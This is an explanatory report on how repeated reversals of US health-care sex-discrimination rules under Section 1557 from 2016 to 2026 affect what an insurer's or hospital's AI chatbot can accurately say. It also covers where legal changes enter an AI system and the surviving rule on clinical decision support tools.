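# Specifying AI behavior when the governing law keeps reversing

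## How legal rules reach an AI system, and how they are undone

Companies now use AI systems to answer questions about insurance, loans and jobs, and sometimes to help decide who gets them. US law covers much of this, but some of that law keeps changing direction. Since 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued three versions of its rule on discrimination in health care, and federal courts have blocked part of each one. Lending rules, hiring rules and laws about AI itself have changed in similar ways. A developer that wants its model to respect the law therefore has to decide which version of the law the model should follow, and as of what date.

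A member might ask a health insurer's chatbot whether a plan may exclude all treatment related to gender transition. The relevant federal statute is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars "covered entities" from discriminating because of sex, race, color, national origin, age or disability. These entities are providers, insurers and programs, most of which are covered because they take federal health funds. Under HHS's 2016 rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), they could not "have or implement a categorical coverage exclusion" for all transition-related services. The 2020 rule dropped that protection, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Final Rule on Section 1557 Non-Discrimination Regulations*. The 2024 rule restored it, but a court suspended the restored text before it took effect and later voided it. The Congressional Research Service's *HHS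 Finalizes Rule Addressing Section 1557* describes rulings by other courts, one of which blocked the 2016 rule's definition of sex discrimination and two of which blocked portions of the 2020 rule.

So the answer "no, your plan can't exclude all transition-related care" was right under one version of the rule and wrong under the next. Even when it was right, a member could not conclude from it that their own treatment was covered. The 2016 rule required a plan to apply the same neutral criteria it used for other care. The law firm Lewis Rice's *Final Rule Regarding Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* pointed out that the rule did not require the plan to cover every medically necessary transition-related service.

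### The ranks of law, and who can undo each

Statutes are the highest-ranking federal law below the Constitution. Congress passes them and only Congress can repeal them, though a court can strike one down as unconstitutional. Repeal has no set timetable and can take years or never happen. Section 1557 remained law throughout the swings over the chatbot's question, while the regulation under it changed.

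Congress often leaves the details of a statute for an agency to fill in by regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* quotes a 1987 appeals court decision that describes a valid regulation as "binding upon all persons, and on the courts". The default procedure for making a regulation, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It reviews the comments, revises the proposal if it sees fit, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. It must then generally wait at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. A White House office reviews significant rules before the agency publishes either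 the proposal or the final text.

Those minimums add up to a couple of months, but the actual process takes much longer. HHS proposed its most recent Section 1557 rule on August 4, 2022 and published the final version on May 6, 2024, 21 months later. The 2020 rule took about a year.

Repealing a regulation is about as slow as adopting one, because an agency must generally go through the same process for both (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025). According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), courts also check whether the agency has explained its departure from the old rule, offered good reasons for the new policy, answered any earlier factual findings it now rejects, and given some consideration to people who had arranged their affairs around the old rule.

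A new president therefore can't cancel a regulation on the first day. Recent presidents have instead ordered a freeze, telling agencies to withdraw final rules that the Federal Register has not yet published and to consider delaying published rules that have not yet taken effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reviewed these options when the second Trump administration inherited the Biden administration's last rules. Delaying a published rule is legally doubtful because, as Bowers and Sheffner report, courts have generally treated the suspension as an amendment, which needs its own notice and comment.

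Some routes are faster. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", for example because delay would harm the public interest. Congress can overturn a rule by passing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast track, particularly in the Senate. It can also deny the agency money to carry the rule out. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its authority, broke the required procedure, violated a constitutional right or acted arbitrarily.

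Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its powers, ranks lower. It has no legal force of its own and generally needs no comment period, so an agency can withdraw it about as easily as it issued it. In 2021 HHS announced, simply by issuing a notification, that it would read Section 1557 to cover gender identity. Secretary Kennedy rescinded that notification with another notice on May 14, 2025, according to the *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2025) in *Neese v. Kennedy*, a lawsuit over the 2021 notification. Companies often follow guidance anyway because it tells them what the enforcing agency is likely to do, and a chatbot can easily make the mistake of repeating it as though it were binding.

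An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies, and the next president can replace it by signing a new one. In 1993, President Clinton replaced President Reagan's 1981 order on White House review of regulations but kept much of the system Reagan had set up. An order can tell HHS to begin repealing a rule, but the rule stays in force until HHS finishes the repeal or a court blocks the rule.

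Court rulings affect all of these, because courts decide what a statute means and whether a regulation fits it. A higher court can reverse a ruling, and Congress can respond by rewriting the statute. Courts can also move much faster than agencies. The O'Neill Institute's *Legal Challenges Against ACA's Section 1557 Anti-Discrimination Protections* recounts that lawsuits followed the 2024 rule almost at once, and that the first rulings came on July 3, 2024, two days before the rule was due to take effect. The final judgment in one of those cases came more than fifteen months later.

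### Four ways to stop a rule without repealing it

A rule can remain unchanged in the printed regulations but have no effect, or apply only to some people. Four terms cover most of these cases.

| Term | What it is | Whom it protects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | A court order that bars a party, here the agency, from acting on a rule while a lawsuit continues | Since 2025, generally only those who sued | Until judgment, unless a court lifts it earlier |
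| Stay | An order that postpones a rule's effective date or suspends its operation | Often everyone under the rule, though lawyers dispute this | Usually until the case ends |
| Vacatur | A court's setting aside of a rule, in whole or in part, so that the affected text has no legal force | On the traditional view, everyone | For good, unless a higher court reverses |
| Non-enforcement | An agency's decision not to pursue violations, with the requirement still on the books | Everyone the agency regulates, but only against that agency | Until the agency reverses course |

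The 2024 rule went through the first three. According to HHS's June 2026 Federal Register notice, a federal court in Mississippi barred the department on July 3, 2024 from enforcing the gender-identity provisions and stayed the effective date of specific parts of the rule. On October 22, 2025, the same court vacated those parts, but only "to the extent" that they expand sex discrimination to include gender-identity discrimination. The rest of the rule remains in force.

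HHS wrote in the notice that it "cannot and will not enforce" the vacated provisions; it cannot because the court vacated them. If HHS had instead chosen not to enforce a valid rule, insurers would still have had to follow it, and a later administration could have begun enforcing it without writing anything new. A chatbot can accurately say that a vacated rule "no longer applies," but it would be wrong to say so about a valid rule that an agency has chosen not to enforce.

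The column on whom each order protects is the least settled. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal courts likely lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, except where the plaintiffs can't get full relief otherwise. The Court did not decide whether the same limit applies to stays and vacatur under the APA. *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains that they might differ because an injunction is an order to a particular party, while a stay suspends the challenged proceeding or order itself. An article in Just Security makes a textual case for the same view, since the APA refers to postponing the effective date of an agency's action, and a rule has one effective date for everybody.

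The Justice Department has argued since 2018 that vacatur, too, should help only the people who sued. Otherwise, it says, challengers will shop for a friendly judge, and a single district court can end a national policy before other courts have considered it. But courts have long used vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) estimates that federal courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946. Justice Kavanaugh has also argued that some challengers would have no remedy if vacatur were limited to the people who sued. Fishermen who think a wastewater rule is too lax gain nothing from an order that exempts them from the rule, because it never regulated them.

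Lower courts have mostly stayed with the traditional view. Blank Rome's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*, a law firm's review from March 2026, cites a Maine court's December 2025 decision about an HHS drug program, which gave relief beyond the plaintiffs. But on October 14, 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows universal vacatur at all. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) lists the question and gives a statistical estimate of a 76 percent chance that the justices will take the case. Arab News' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges* (2026) describes the appeal as a follow-up to the *CASA* victory. If the government wins, a court could find a rule unlawful and the rule would still bind every insurer that had not sued. An insurer's chatbot would then need information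 on whether the insurer was a party to the case before it could say whether the rule applied.

### Where a change in the law enters an AI system

None of these events changes a chatbot until someone updates the system, and there are at least six places to do that.

The most general is the model specification, a developer's written account of how its AI models should behave, used in training and evaluation. (Anthropic calls its own a constitution.) A specification might include an instruction to respect the law without mentioning insurance. Fine-tuning is further training that teaches the model to follow the specification. People or other AI models rate the model's outputs against the specification, and the developer adjusts the model toward the outputs that score well. Before fine-tuning, the model has already learned from a large body of text. For the question about transition-related care,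 that text is likely to include pages from 2016, 2020 and 2024, each presenting a different rule as current.

The system prompt is text that the company running the chatbot places before every conversation. An insurer could use it to say which state's members the chatbot serves, or to forbid it from predicting coverage. Filters are separate models that screen the chatbot's inputs or outputs and block some of them. Retrieved documents are pages the software looks up when a question arrives, such as the member's plan booklet or the text of a regulation, so that the model can answer from them rather than from what it learned in training. The last place is the deployer's own software, the ordinary code around the model. That code controls whether the chatbot can only talk or can also approve a claim, and it can determine an outcome regardless of what the model writes.

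In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a system work out whose law applies by combining legal databases with rules about jurisdiction in the system prompt and surrounding software. Each jurisdiction would have its own regularly updated database, which the system could query as it answers. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers, users or someone else should choose the jurisdiction.

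The developer usually controls the specification and the fine-tuning, while the insurer controls its prompt, documents and code. Section 1557 binds the insurer, but the insurer often has no control over the parts of the system that are hardest to change.

### Binding the company, informing the member, acting on the claim

Discussions of AI and law often conflate a company's legal obligations, the information a model gives people about the law, and the model's own conduct. Kolt and colleagues make part of this distinction by separating the regulation of companies that build and use AI from "legal alignment", research on designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Current law does not treat an AI system as a legal actor with its own duties, but a legally aligned system would still follow the rules that would bind a person in its place. Developers can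 choose whether to design a system this way.

In November 2025, just after the vacatur, the vacated provisions no longer forbid the insurer from adopting a blanket exclusion, although the statute and state law may still matter. If its plan still covers the treatment the member asked about, the chatbot should give a longer answer than before, explaining that the federal rule has changed but the plan still covers the treatment on the terms set out in the booklet. The claims-processing system should work as it did before, because it applies the plan and the plan has not changed. An engineer who responded to the ruling by switching both systems to "excluded" would cause the chatbot to misinform the member and the claims system to wrongly deny the claim.

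Timing makes this harder. A regulation takes a year or two to write, a president can replace an executive order in a day, and a court can suspend a rule 48 hours before it starts. The parts of an AI system also change at different speeds. An insurer can edit a prompt in an afternoon, but changes to training have to wait for the developer's next model. The update lag is the time between a change in the law and the matching change in a system's behavior, and one system can have several lags at once. An insurer that had prepared its chatbot for the 2024 rule would have had two days to remove the new answer from its prompt and documents. If the developer had also trained that answer into the model, the insurer could only have written instructions to override it.

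## Whether a rule is in force: health care sex-discrimination rules from 2016 to 2026

When insurers got two days' notice in July 2024, the meaning of "on the basis of sex" had been in dispute for eight years. The phrase comes from Title IX, a 1972 law that forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education. Section 1557 applies that ban to health programs without defining sex discrimination itself. Congress hasn't changed the wording since the dispute began, but HHS has read it differently under different presidents, and courts have disagreed about whether HHS could adopt each reading.

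### Adopted, voided, repealed and half restored

HHS published its first rule on May 18, 2016, and most of it took effect on July 18. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellees* (2026), the rule counted gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The ban on blanket exclusions started later because insurers needed time to redesign their plans. Like other provisions that changed plan benefits, it applied only from a plan's first year beginning on or after January 1, 2017.

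On December 31, 2016, a federal judge in Texas barred HHS from enforcing the gender-identity provisions anywhere in the country. A Catholic hospital system, other religious providers and a group of states had brought the case, *Franciscan Alliance v. Burwell*. The judge concluded that Congress had meant biological sex in 1972 and that HHS couldn't broaden the term by regulation. The order came one day before the ban on exclusions would have reached the first private plans, so HHS seems never to have been able to enforce the ban against them. Patients could still sue their insurers, because the order bound only HHS.

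The same judge vacated the provisions on October 15, 2019. By then HHS, under a new administration, had already proposed a replacement, which it published on June 19, 2020. The 2020 rule removed the old definition and, according to the Department of Justice, paraphrased the statute without supplying a new definition. An insurer could tell from the text that sex discrimination was illegal, but not whether that included discrimination based on gender identity.

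Four days before HHS published the rule, the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. In *Walker v. Azar*, a federal judge in Brooklyn blocked the repeal of the 2016 definitions on August 17, the day before the rule was to take effect, largely because HHS had not dealt with *Bostock*.

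The Brooklyn judge had stopped HHS from repealing words that the Texas judge had voided ten months earlier. On September 2, in *Whitman-Walker Clinic v. HHS*, a judge in Washington, DC, took a more cautious approach. That judge kept the 2016 rule's reference to "sex stereotyping" in force because no court had vacated it, but would not restore the reference to gender identity. In late 2020, a lawyer could have cited a court order to argue either that the federal regulation covered gender identity or that it did not.

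In its notification of May 10, 2021, the guidance described earlier, HHS tried to settle the matter by relying on *Bostock*, without issuing a new regulation. A Texas judge set the notification aside in 2022. An appeals court threw out that ruling in December 2024 because the doctors who had sued hadn't shown that the notification threatened them. HHS withdrew the notification five months later.

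### A rule that neither side wanted

The 2024 rule put the definition back into regulation. It defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on sex characteristics, pregnancy, sexual orientation, gender identity and sex stereotypes. It again barred plans from excluding all transition-related care. It also barred covered entities from refusing a service for gender transition that they would provide for another purpose, if the refusal was based on the patient's sex assigned at birth or gender identity.

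Fifteen states, led by Tennessee, sued in Mississippi on May 30, 2024. Judge Louis Guirola issued the injunction and stay on July 3, and the government appealed on August 30, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *State of Tennessee v. Becerra*. After the change of president in January 2025, the two sides agreed to drop the appeal, and the appeals court dismissed it in March.

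By this point the plaintiffs and the defendants both objected to the rule. President Trump had signed two executive orders that conflicted with it, and in one he told agencies to remove regulations that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology." The Justice Department nevertheless asked Guirola to dismiss the case as premature, arguing that the states no longer faced any threat from HHS.

Guirola refused to dismiss the case. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he pointed out that HHS remained bound by the rule until it repealed the rule through notice and comment. HHS had offered no evidence that it had begun that process, telling the court only that the rule "remains under consideration at HHS." Dismissal would also have ended the injunction, and private citizens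 could then have sued the states for gender-identity discrimination regardless of the president's policy.

So nine months after the president disavowed the gender-identity provisions, a court still considered them a current threat. If an engineer had updated a chatbot in January 2025 to say that HHS was not enforcing the provisions because of the executive orders, the chatbot would have been right about enforcement but wrong about the reason. The July 2024 injunction had already stopped HHS from enforcing them. If the court had lifted the injunction, the chatbot's answer would have immediately become wrong.

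On October 22, 2025, Guirola vacated the provisions. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) also declares that HHS exceeded its authority when it read Title IX, as incorporated into Section 1557, to prohibit gender-identity discrimination. That declaration is broader than the vacatur because it concerns HHS's reading of the statute as well as the text of one rule.

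### Two readings of "on the basis of sex"

Guirola's opinion starts with what "sex" meant when Congress wrote Title IX. Dictionaries from the late 1960s and early 1970s defined it by the physical and reproductive differences between male and female. HHS itself had discussed sex and gender identity as different things when it explained the rule. HHS had relied mainly on *Bostock*, but Guirola had two reasons for not applying it to health care.

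The more important one for insurers concerns causation. *Bostock* uses a "but-for" test, under which sex is a cause if changing only the employee's sex would change the employer's decision. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court applied that reasoning to a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria. It imagined a girl with unwanted facial hair. The law lets her have the drugs if a doctor has diagnosed her with male-pattern hair growth, but not if the diagnosis is gender dysphoria. If she were a boy with gender dysphoria, the law would still forbid the drugs, so the outcome depends on the diagnosis rather than on sex.

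Guirola changed the example to surgery. Under the opinion's reasoning, a surgeon who performs mastectomies on patients with breast cancer but not on patients with gender dysphoria is deciding based on diagnosis. Guirola said that a surgeon who operated on women with breast cancer but turned away men with breast cancer would be discriminating by sex.

The other reason is that the two statutes are structured differently. Title VII generally requires employers to disregard sex. Title IX and its regulations allow schools to separate students by sex in housing, locker rooms and some sports. Following an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision, Guirola reasoned that these permissions would lose their meaning if "sex" also covered gender identity, because a school could not then assign a transgender student to a facility by sex rather than gender identity.

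HHS had argued the opposite in 2022 and 2024. It accepted, for the sake of argument, that "sex" means biological sex, because the *Bostock* Court had assumed the same and still ruled for the transgender employee. On this view, the old dictionaries settle very little, because an employer who penalizes a person for being transgender has to take that person's sex into account, and the same should hold for a hospital or an insurer. The phrases "because of sex" and "on the basis of sex" are close, and courts have long used Title VII decisions to interpret Title IX. A good number of judges found this persuasive. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026) reports that several lower federal courts had extended *Bostock* to Title IX, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that the Mississippi ruling contrasted with some of those decisions.

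On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted Title IX itself in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, upholding state laws that limit girls' and women's school sports teams to biological females. The majority wrote that "sex" in the statute could not "plausibly be interpreted" to mean anything but biological sex. It called *Bostock* irrelevant to the "very different statutory and factual context" of sports.

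Lawyers immediately disagreed about what this means for health care. The Rapides Parish School Board (2026), which is suing HHS in Louisiana over several gender-identity rules, told the court that the same holds for Section 1557 because the statute incorporates Title IX. In *Supreme Court's Title IX Ruling Is Not the Last Word*, the lawyer de Kervor acknowledged that the sentence about biological sex gives opponents of transgender patients' claims "new ammunition," but stressed that the case concerned athletics.

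The school board's argument is probably too hasty. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*, joined the majority and, according to the Congressional Research Service, added that the two decisions are consistent because both take sex to mean biological sex. If so, adopting the biological definition doesn't by itself defeat a claim built on *Bostock*. The majority also set *Bostock* aside because Title IX lets schools run separate teams, and no provision that clear exists for insurance coverage. But patients also have to overcome *Skrmetti*, which counters much of the argument about causation, although it was decided under the Constitution and not Section 1557. Someone challenging a plan exclusion at the end of 2026 has a case, but a considerably harder one than in the summer of 2020.

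### Who is bound, and for how long

HHS didn't appeal the October 2025 judgment. The Department of Justice confirmed in May 2026 that the time to do so had run out.

Four months before Guirola ruled, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* limited injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. The decision had little effect on the outcome because the states had dropped their request for an injunction and asked for vacatur, which *CASA* did not restrict. Guirola's opinion doesn't cite *CASA*. It relies on decisions from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above the Mississippi court, that judges ordinarily vacate an unlawful rule for everybody.

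*CASA* mattered more for the period before the judgment. An insurer in Oregon, for example, was not a party to the case, so after June 2025 it was doubtful that the 2024 injunction still protected it. The stay that Guirola had issued with the injunction presumably did. A federal court in Texas had also issued a nationwide stay, which was still in effect in May 2026.

Guirola followed Fifth Circuit decisions, one of which came from a suit by the Texas Medical Association. The government now faces the same group in its October 2026 petition asking the Supreme Court to end universal vacatur. The Department of Justice argues that a Mississippi clinic's lawsuit is pointless because Guirola vacated the provisions for everyone, yet in a footnote it preserves its argument that courts have no power to vacate rules at all. A Supreme Court ruling for the government wouldn't by itself reopen the *Tennessee*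 judgment, which is final, but it could give insurers and patients a new reason to argue about whom the judgment covers.

The clinic's case shows that a final judgment can leave related disputes unresolved. McComb Children's Clinic, which doesn't provide or refer patients for gender transition, sued over the 2024 rule in May 2024. Guirola's court dismissed the suit as moot in February 2026 because the clinic already had what it had asked for. The clinic appealed because the "sex stereotypes" entry remains in the rule's list, and it fears that HHS could use that entry to bring back the gender-identity requirement. The clinic pointed out that HHS had changed its view three times since 2020. The district court responded that using the entry this way would violate its judgment and skip notice and comment. The Fifth Circuit clerk's letter in *McComb Children's Clinic v. Kennedy* (2026) tentatively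 scheduled argument for the week of October 5, 2026. Florida has a similar appeal before the Eleventh Circuit.

Some organizations have won their own protection in court. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld a permanent injunction for the *Franciscan Alliance* plaintiffs under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits how far the federal government can burden religious exercise. The Catholic Benefits Association later won a ruling under the same act against the gender-identity part of the 2024 rule. If a future HHS readopted the provisions, a chatbot run by one of these organizations could need to answer questions about them differently from a competitor's chatbot.

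### What the vacatur left open

The judgment stops HHS from using the vacated text, but it doesn't repeal Section 1557, and patients can still sue under the statute directly. Guirola acknowledges this in his opinion. A judge in another state can disagree with the opinion and rule for the patient.

Two cases against insurers in the western United States show how unsettled such suits are. On April 18, 2025, while the 2024 provisions were on hold, a federal court in Washington State ruled that Premera Blue Cross had violated Section 1557 by categorically excluding mastectomies for transgender youth (NFP, *Court Finds Gender-Affirming Care Exclusion Violates ACA Section 1557*, 2025). *High Court's Trans Ruling Doesn't Change Insurer's ACA Loss* (Ferrarin, 2025) reported in August that Premera had asked the judge to reconsider after *Skrmetti* and that the judge had reaffirmed the ruling.

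In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Washington, ruled differently in a case against Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois, which had administered an employer's plan that excluded this care. A lower court had found the company liable for sex discrimination. The Ninth Circuit said that analysis "cannot stand" after *Skrmetti*, in a decision covered by Bloomberg Law's *Blue Cross Transgender Coverage Challenge Will Get Another Look* (2025). The law firm Horvitz & Levy noted that the patients could still win when the lower court reconsidered the case. The Ninth Circuit (2025) also rejected the company's defense that it had merely applied terms the employer had written, holding that an administrator can be liable under Section 1557 for carrying out someone else's unlawful plan. A company that automates claims therefore can't assume that its software is legally safe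 just because the exclusion came from the customer.

A lawyer for the Premera plaintiffs, quoted by Lambda Legal, said Washington requires insurers to cover the care in question without age limits. If that's right, a Washington plan's exclusion could be illegal under state law even if Section 1557 didn't prohibit it.

When a court voids a new rule, lawyers often argue that the previous rule comes back. The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, quoted a lawyer who had worked on challenges to the rule as asking, "What rule is left?" The dispute may have little practical effect for gender identity, because the 2020 rule had no definition to bring back and the Texas court had already vacated the 2016 definition. The rest of the 2024 rule remained in force, including its list of the other kinds of sex discrimination and its provision on clinical decision tools, so an insurer that responded to the judgment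 by loading the whole 2020 rule into its chatbot would be making a serious mistake.

### Seven months before the official notice

HHS published its notice of the judgment in the Federal Register on June 2, 2026, 223 days after Guirola signed the judgment. The delay had no legal effect, because the provisions had been void since October 2025 and HHS wrote that its notice creates no legal obligations or rights. But a company that waited for the agency to announce the change would have relied on outdated information for more than seven months.

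The Tennessee Attorney General's Office published *Tennessee Secures Nationwide Victory against Radical Gender Ideology in Healthcare* (2025) the day after the ruling. It is accurate on the main point, that a court had struck down the gender-identity provisions nationwide. But it is a statement by the winning side, and it says the provisions would have forced doctors to perform transition procedures. The 2024 rule let a provider decline for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, so a chatbot shouldn't use that description as a neutral summary of what the court voided.

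Other sources were easy to misread. The judgment left the regulation's entries on sexual orientation and sex stereotypes in place, and the states had abandoned their claim about sexual orientation. But a photo caption in The Dialog said the judge had struck down a regulation that extended the ban to sexual orientation, gender identity and sex stereotypes, which a reader would naturally take to mean that all three were gone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in March 2026, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. A system could also misread the court's own opinion by taking one sentence out of context. Guirola wrote that "the Rule has not yet gone into effect," which was true of the provisions under challenge, but most of the 2024 rule had been in effect since July 5, 2024.

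The editors of the Code of Federal Regulations, the most authoritative source, change its text when an agency publishes an instruction to amend it. HHS's notice, labeled a "notification of court decision," contains no such instruction, so it did not remove the vacated words from the code. A chatbot that looks up the regulation there can therefore retrieve a void provision with no warning attached.

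Guirola vacated the sections on the court's list only as far as they reach gender identity, so deleting them wouldn't solve this. One of them, section 92.208, bars covered entities from taking a person's sex into account when they apply rules about marital, parental or family status. A hospital still can't treat married women differently from married men under such a rule. Another section requires covered entities to adopt a written policy against discrimination, including by race and disability, and that requirement also remains in force. HHS said in a press release that it would keep enforcing the protections the judgment did not affect. A retrieval system needs a note next to the printed text showing which part of its meaning is void, since when, and under which court order.

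### Other federal rules moving at the same time

A member's question about transition-related care can also depend on federal rules outside Section 1557, and several of those moved in 2026.

HHS had proposed barring hospitals from Medicare and Medicaid if they performed transition-related procedures on minors, but it dropped the proposal in July. A chatbot that told hospital staff in the spring that this condition was coming would have been describing a real proposal that never became law.

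In August a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in a dispute over essential health benefits, the categories of care that individual and small-group plans must cover. HHS had told insurers to stop counting transition-related procedures toward those benefits from 2026. This issue is separate from whether excluding the procedures is discrimination. An insurer can choose to cover care that isn't an essential benefit, and leaving a treatment off the list doesn't establish that a plan may lawfully exclude it.

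Disability law offers a third route to the same coverage. In 2024 HHS said that gender dysphoria might qualify as a disability under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers recipients of federal money. It later proposed to exclude gender dysphoria unless a physical impairment causes it. In July 2026 the Rapides Parish School Board still listed the 2024 version among the rules on the books, and by November HHS had reportedly finished the new one. The board also listed a rule on conditions for HHS grants. HHS had proposed changes to that rule on May 29, 2026. The board told the court that such proposals can take years to finalize and that new lawsuits may then block them, a claim well supported by the past decade.

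### One question on five dates

The insurance member asked whether a plan may exclude all treatment related to gender transition. The table gives the answer for a private plan whose insurer takes federal health funds. It leaves out state law and religious exemptions. The last column counts changes in the status of HHS's rules and guidance on gender identity since the row above, or since the start of 2016 for the first row.

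| Date of the question | HHS regulation | Statute and guidance | Accurate short answer | Status changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2016 | 2016 rule in effect; ban on blanket exclusions due to start with plan years from January 2017 | Section 1557 in force | For now, yes under the rule. From your next plan year, no. | 1 |
| December 1, 2019 | Gender-identity provisions vacated | Section 1557 in force; some courts read it to cover gender identity | HHS's rule doesn't forbid it, but a court might find that the statute does. | 2 |
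| December 1, 2020 | 2020 rule in effect with no ban on such exclusions; courts have blocked parts of it | Section 1557 in force; *Bostock* strengthens patients' claims | No rule specifically forbids it. Whether the statute does is disputed. | 2 |
| August 1, 2024 | 2024 ban published but stayed; most of the 2024 rule in effect | Section 1557 in force; 2021 notification set aside, with an appeal pending | A new federal ban exists on paper, but a court has put it on hold. | 3 |
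| December 1, 2026 | 2024 ban vacated; the rest of the rule in effect | Section 1557 in force; 2021 notification withdrawn; *Skrmetti* and *B.P.J.* weaken patients' claims | No HHS rule forbids it. A claim under the statute is harder than it was, but still possible. | 2 |

The legal status changed ten times between July 2016 and October 2025, slightly more than once a year. The count includes the three rules taking effect, the two *Franciscan Alliance* orders, the *Walker* order, the 2024 stay, the 2025 vacatur, and the issuing and withdrawal of the 2021 notification. It excludes proposals, the 2026 notice, the litigation over the notification, and orders such as *Whitman-Walker* that added nothing on gender identity. A stricter or looser definition of a status change would move the total by a few.

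The changes were unevenly spaced. Two fell on consecutive days in August 2020, and two more came two days apart in July 2024. The regulation did not change for nearly four years in between. Section 1557 stayed in force throughout, so a chatbot that said only "federal law prohibits sex discrimination in health care" would have been correct on all five dates but almost useless to the member.

Courts made five of the ten changes, and HHS made the other five. HHS published each of its three rules about two months before the rule took effect, which gave a careful company time to prepare. The five court orders and HHS's two changes in guidance came with no such waiting period.

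## What remains after a partial reversal: the rule on clinical decision tools

The October 2025 judgment voided the gender-identity parts of the 2024 rule and left the rest in place, including the section that deals most directly with AI. That section, 45 C.F.R. § 92.210, prohibits covered entities from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". An engineer who heard only that a court had struck down the 2024 rule might delete the whole rule from a hospital chatbot's documents, and staff using the chatbot would then not learn from it about a duty the hospital still has.

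### What section 92.210 requires

eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, defines these tools broadly as any "automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. This includes both a paper flowchart for emergency triage and a neural network that predicts sepsis. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2024 that the rule also covers the algorithms insurers use to judge medical necessity and to approve treatment in advance (prior authorization). HHS presumably regarded billing and scheduling algorithms as outside the rule, since it asked for more information on whether to add them.

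An insurer's claims software is therefore a decision support tool if the insurer uses it to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. A chatbot that only explains the plan booklet probably isn't one, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the insurer that runs it. A general-purpose chatbot becomes such a tool once a doctor at a covered hospital uses it to help choose a treatment, even if its developer never meant it for medicine.

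Paragraph (a) of the section bars discrimination through these tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It took effect with most of the rule on July 5, 2024. Paragraph (b) requires covered entities to make ongoing "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools they use that take any of those traits as an input. Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. Covered entities had until May 1, 2025, to comply with (b) and (c).

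Paragraph (a) is broader than the other two. If a program predicts patients' needs from their past medical spending and has no field for race, a hospital needn't list it under (b). But the program could still underestimate the needs of a group that has had less access to care. Whether that alone would violate (a) depends partly on disparate impact, a contested theory under which unequal and unjustified effects can count as discrimination without proof of intent.

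*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained what the office meant by "reasonable efforts." The letter was dated January 10, 2025, ten days before the change of president. The office would decide case by case, and would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It might also consider what information was available when the hospital used the tool, whether the hospital had customized it, whether the developer had disclosed the tool's inputs or potential for discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating such tools. It would probably scrutinize the use of race more closely than the use of age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose.

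The letter doesn't prescribe particular steps, but it suggests asking vendors about input variables, checking published research, keeping a registry of tools, auditing their performance and letting staff override them. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* adds that a hospital could document its efforts by filling in a checklist for each tool it assesses. The firm also points out that the hospital has to comply whether or not the developer is liable.

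One of the letter's examples fits the regulation poorly. The office says that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, can read too high in patients with darker skin, and that hospitals may have to reduce the resulting risk. But an oximeter has no input for race, and paragraph (c) applies only to tools identified under (b), so a hospital could reasonably argue that only (a) covers the device. The letter is guidance, and a court would start from the text of the regulation.

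It was also unclear how actively HHS would enforce the section, though the duty applies regardless of enforcement. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology told its members that HHS's intentions had become less clear after a change in policy priorities, a large reorganization and the removal of several compliance resources from the web.

### What the court left alone

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi listed eleven provisions in its judgment. Six are in part 92 and cover the definition of sex discrimination, equal access to care, insurance coverage, nondiscrimination policies, public notices, and rules about marital or family status. Section 92.210, which is also in part 92, isn't on the list. In its June 2026 Federal Register notice, HHS wrote that "the other provisions of the 2024 Rule remain in force."

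The regulation also has a severability clause, so if one provision is invalid, the others survive. The clause applies even when a provision is invalid only "as applied to any person or circumstance", so a court can invalidate one application of a provision and leave its other applications in force.

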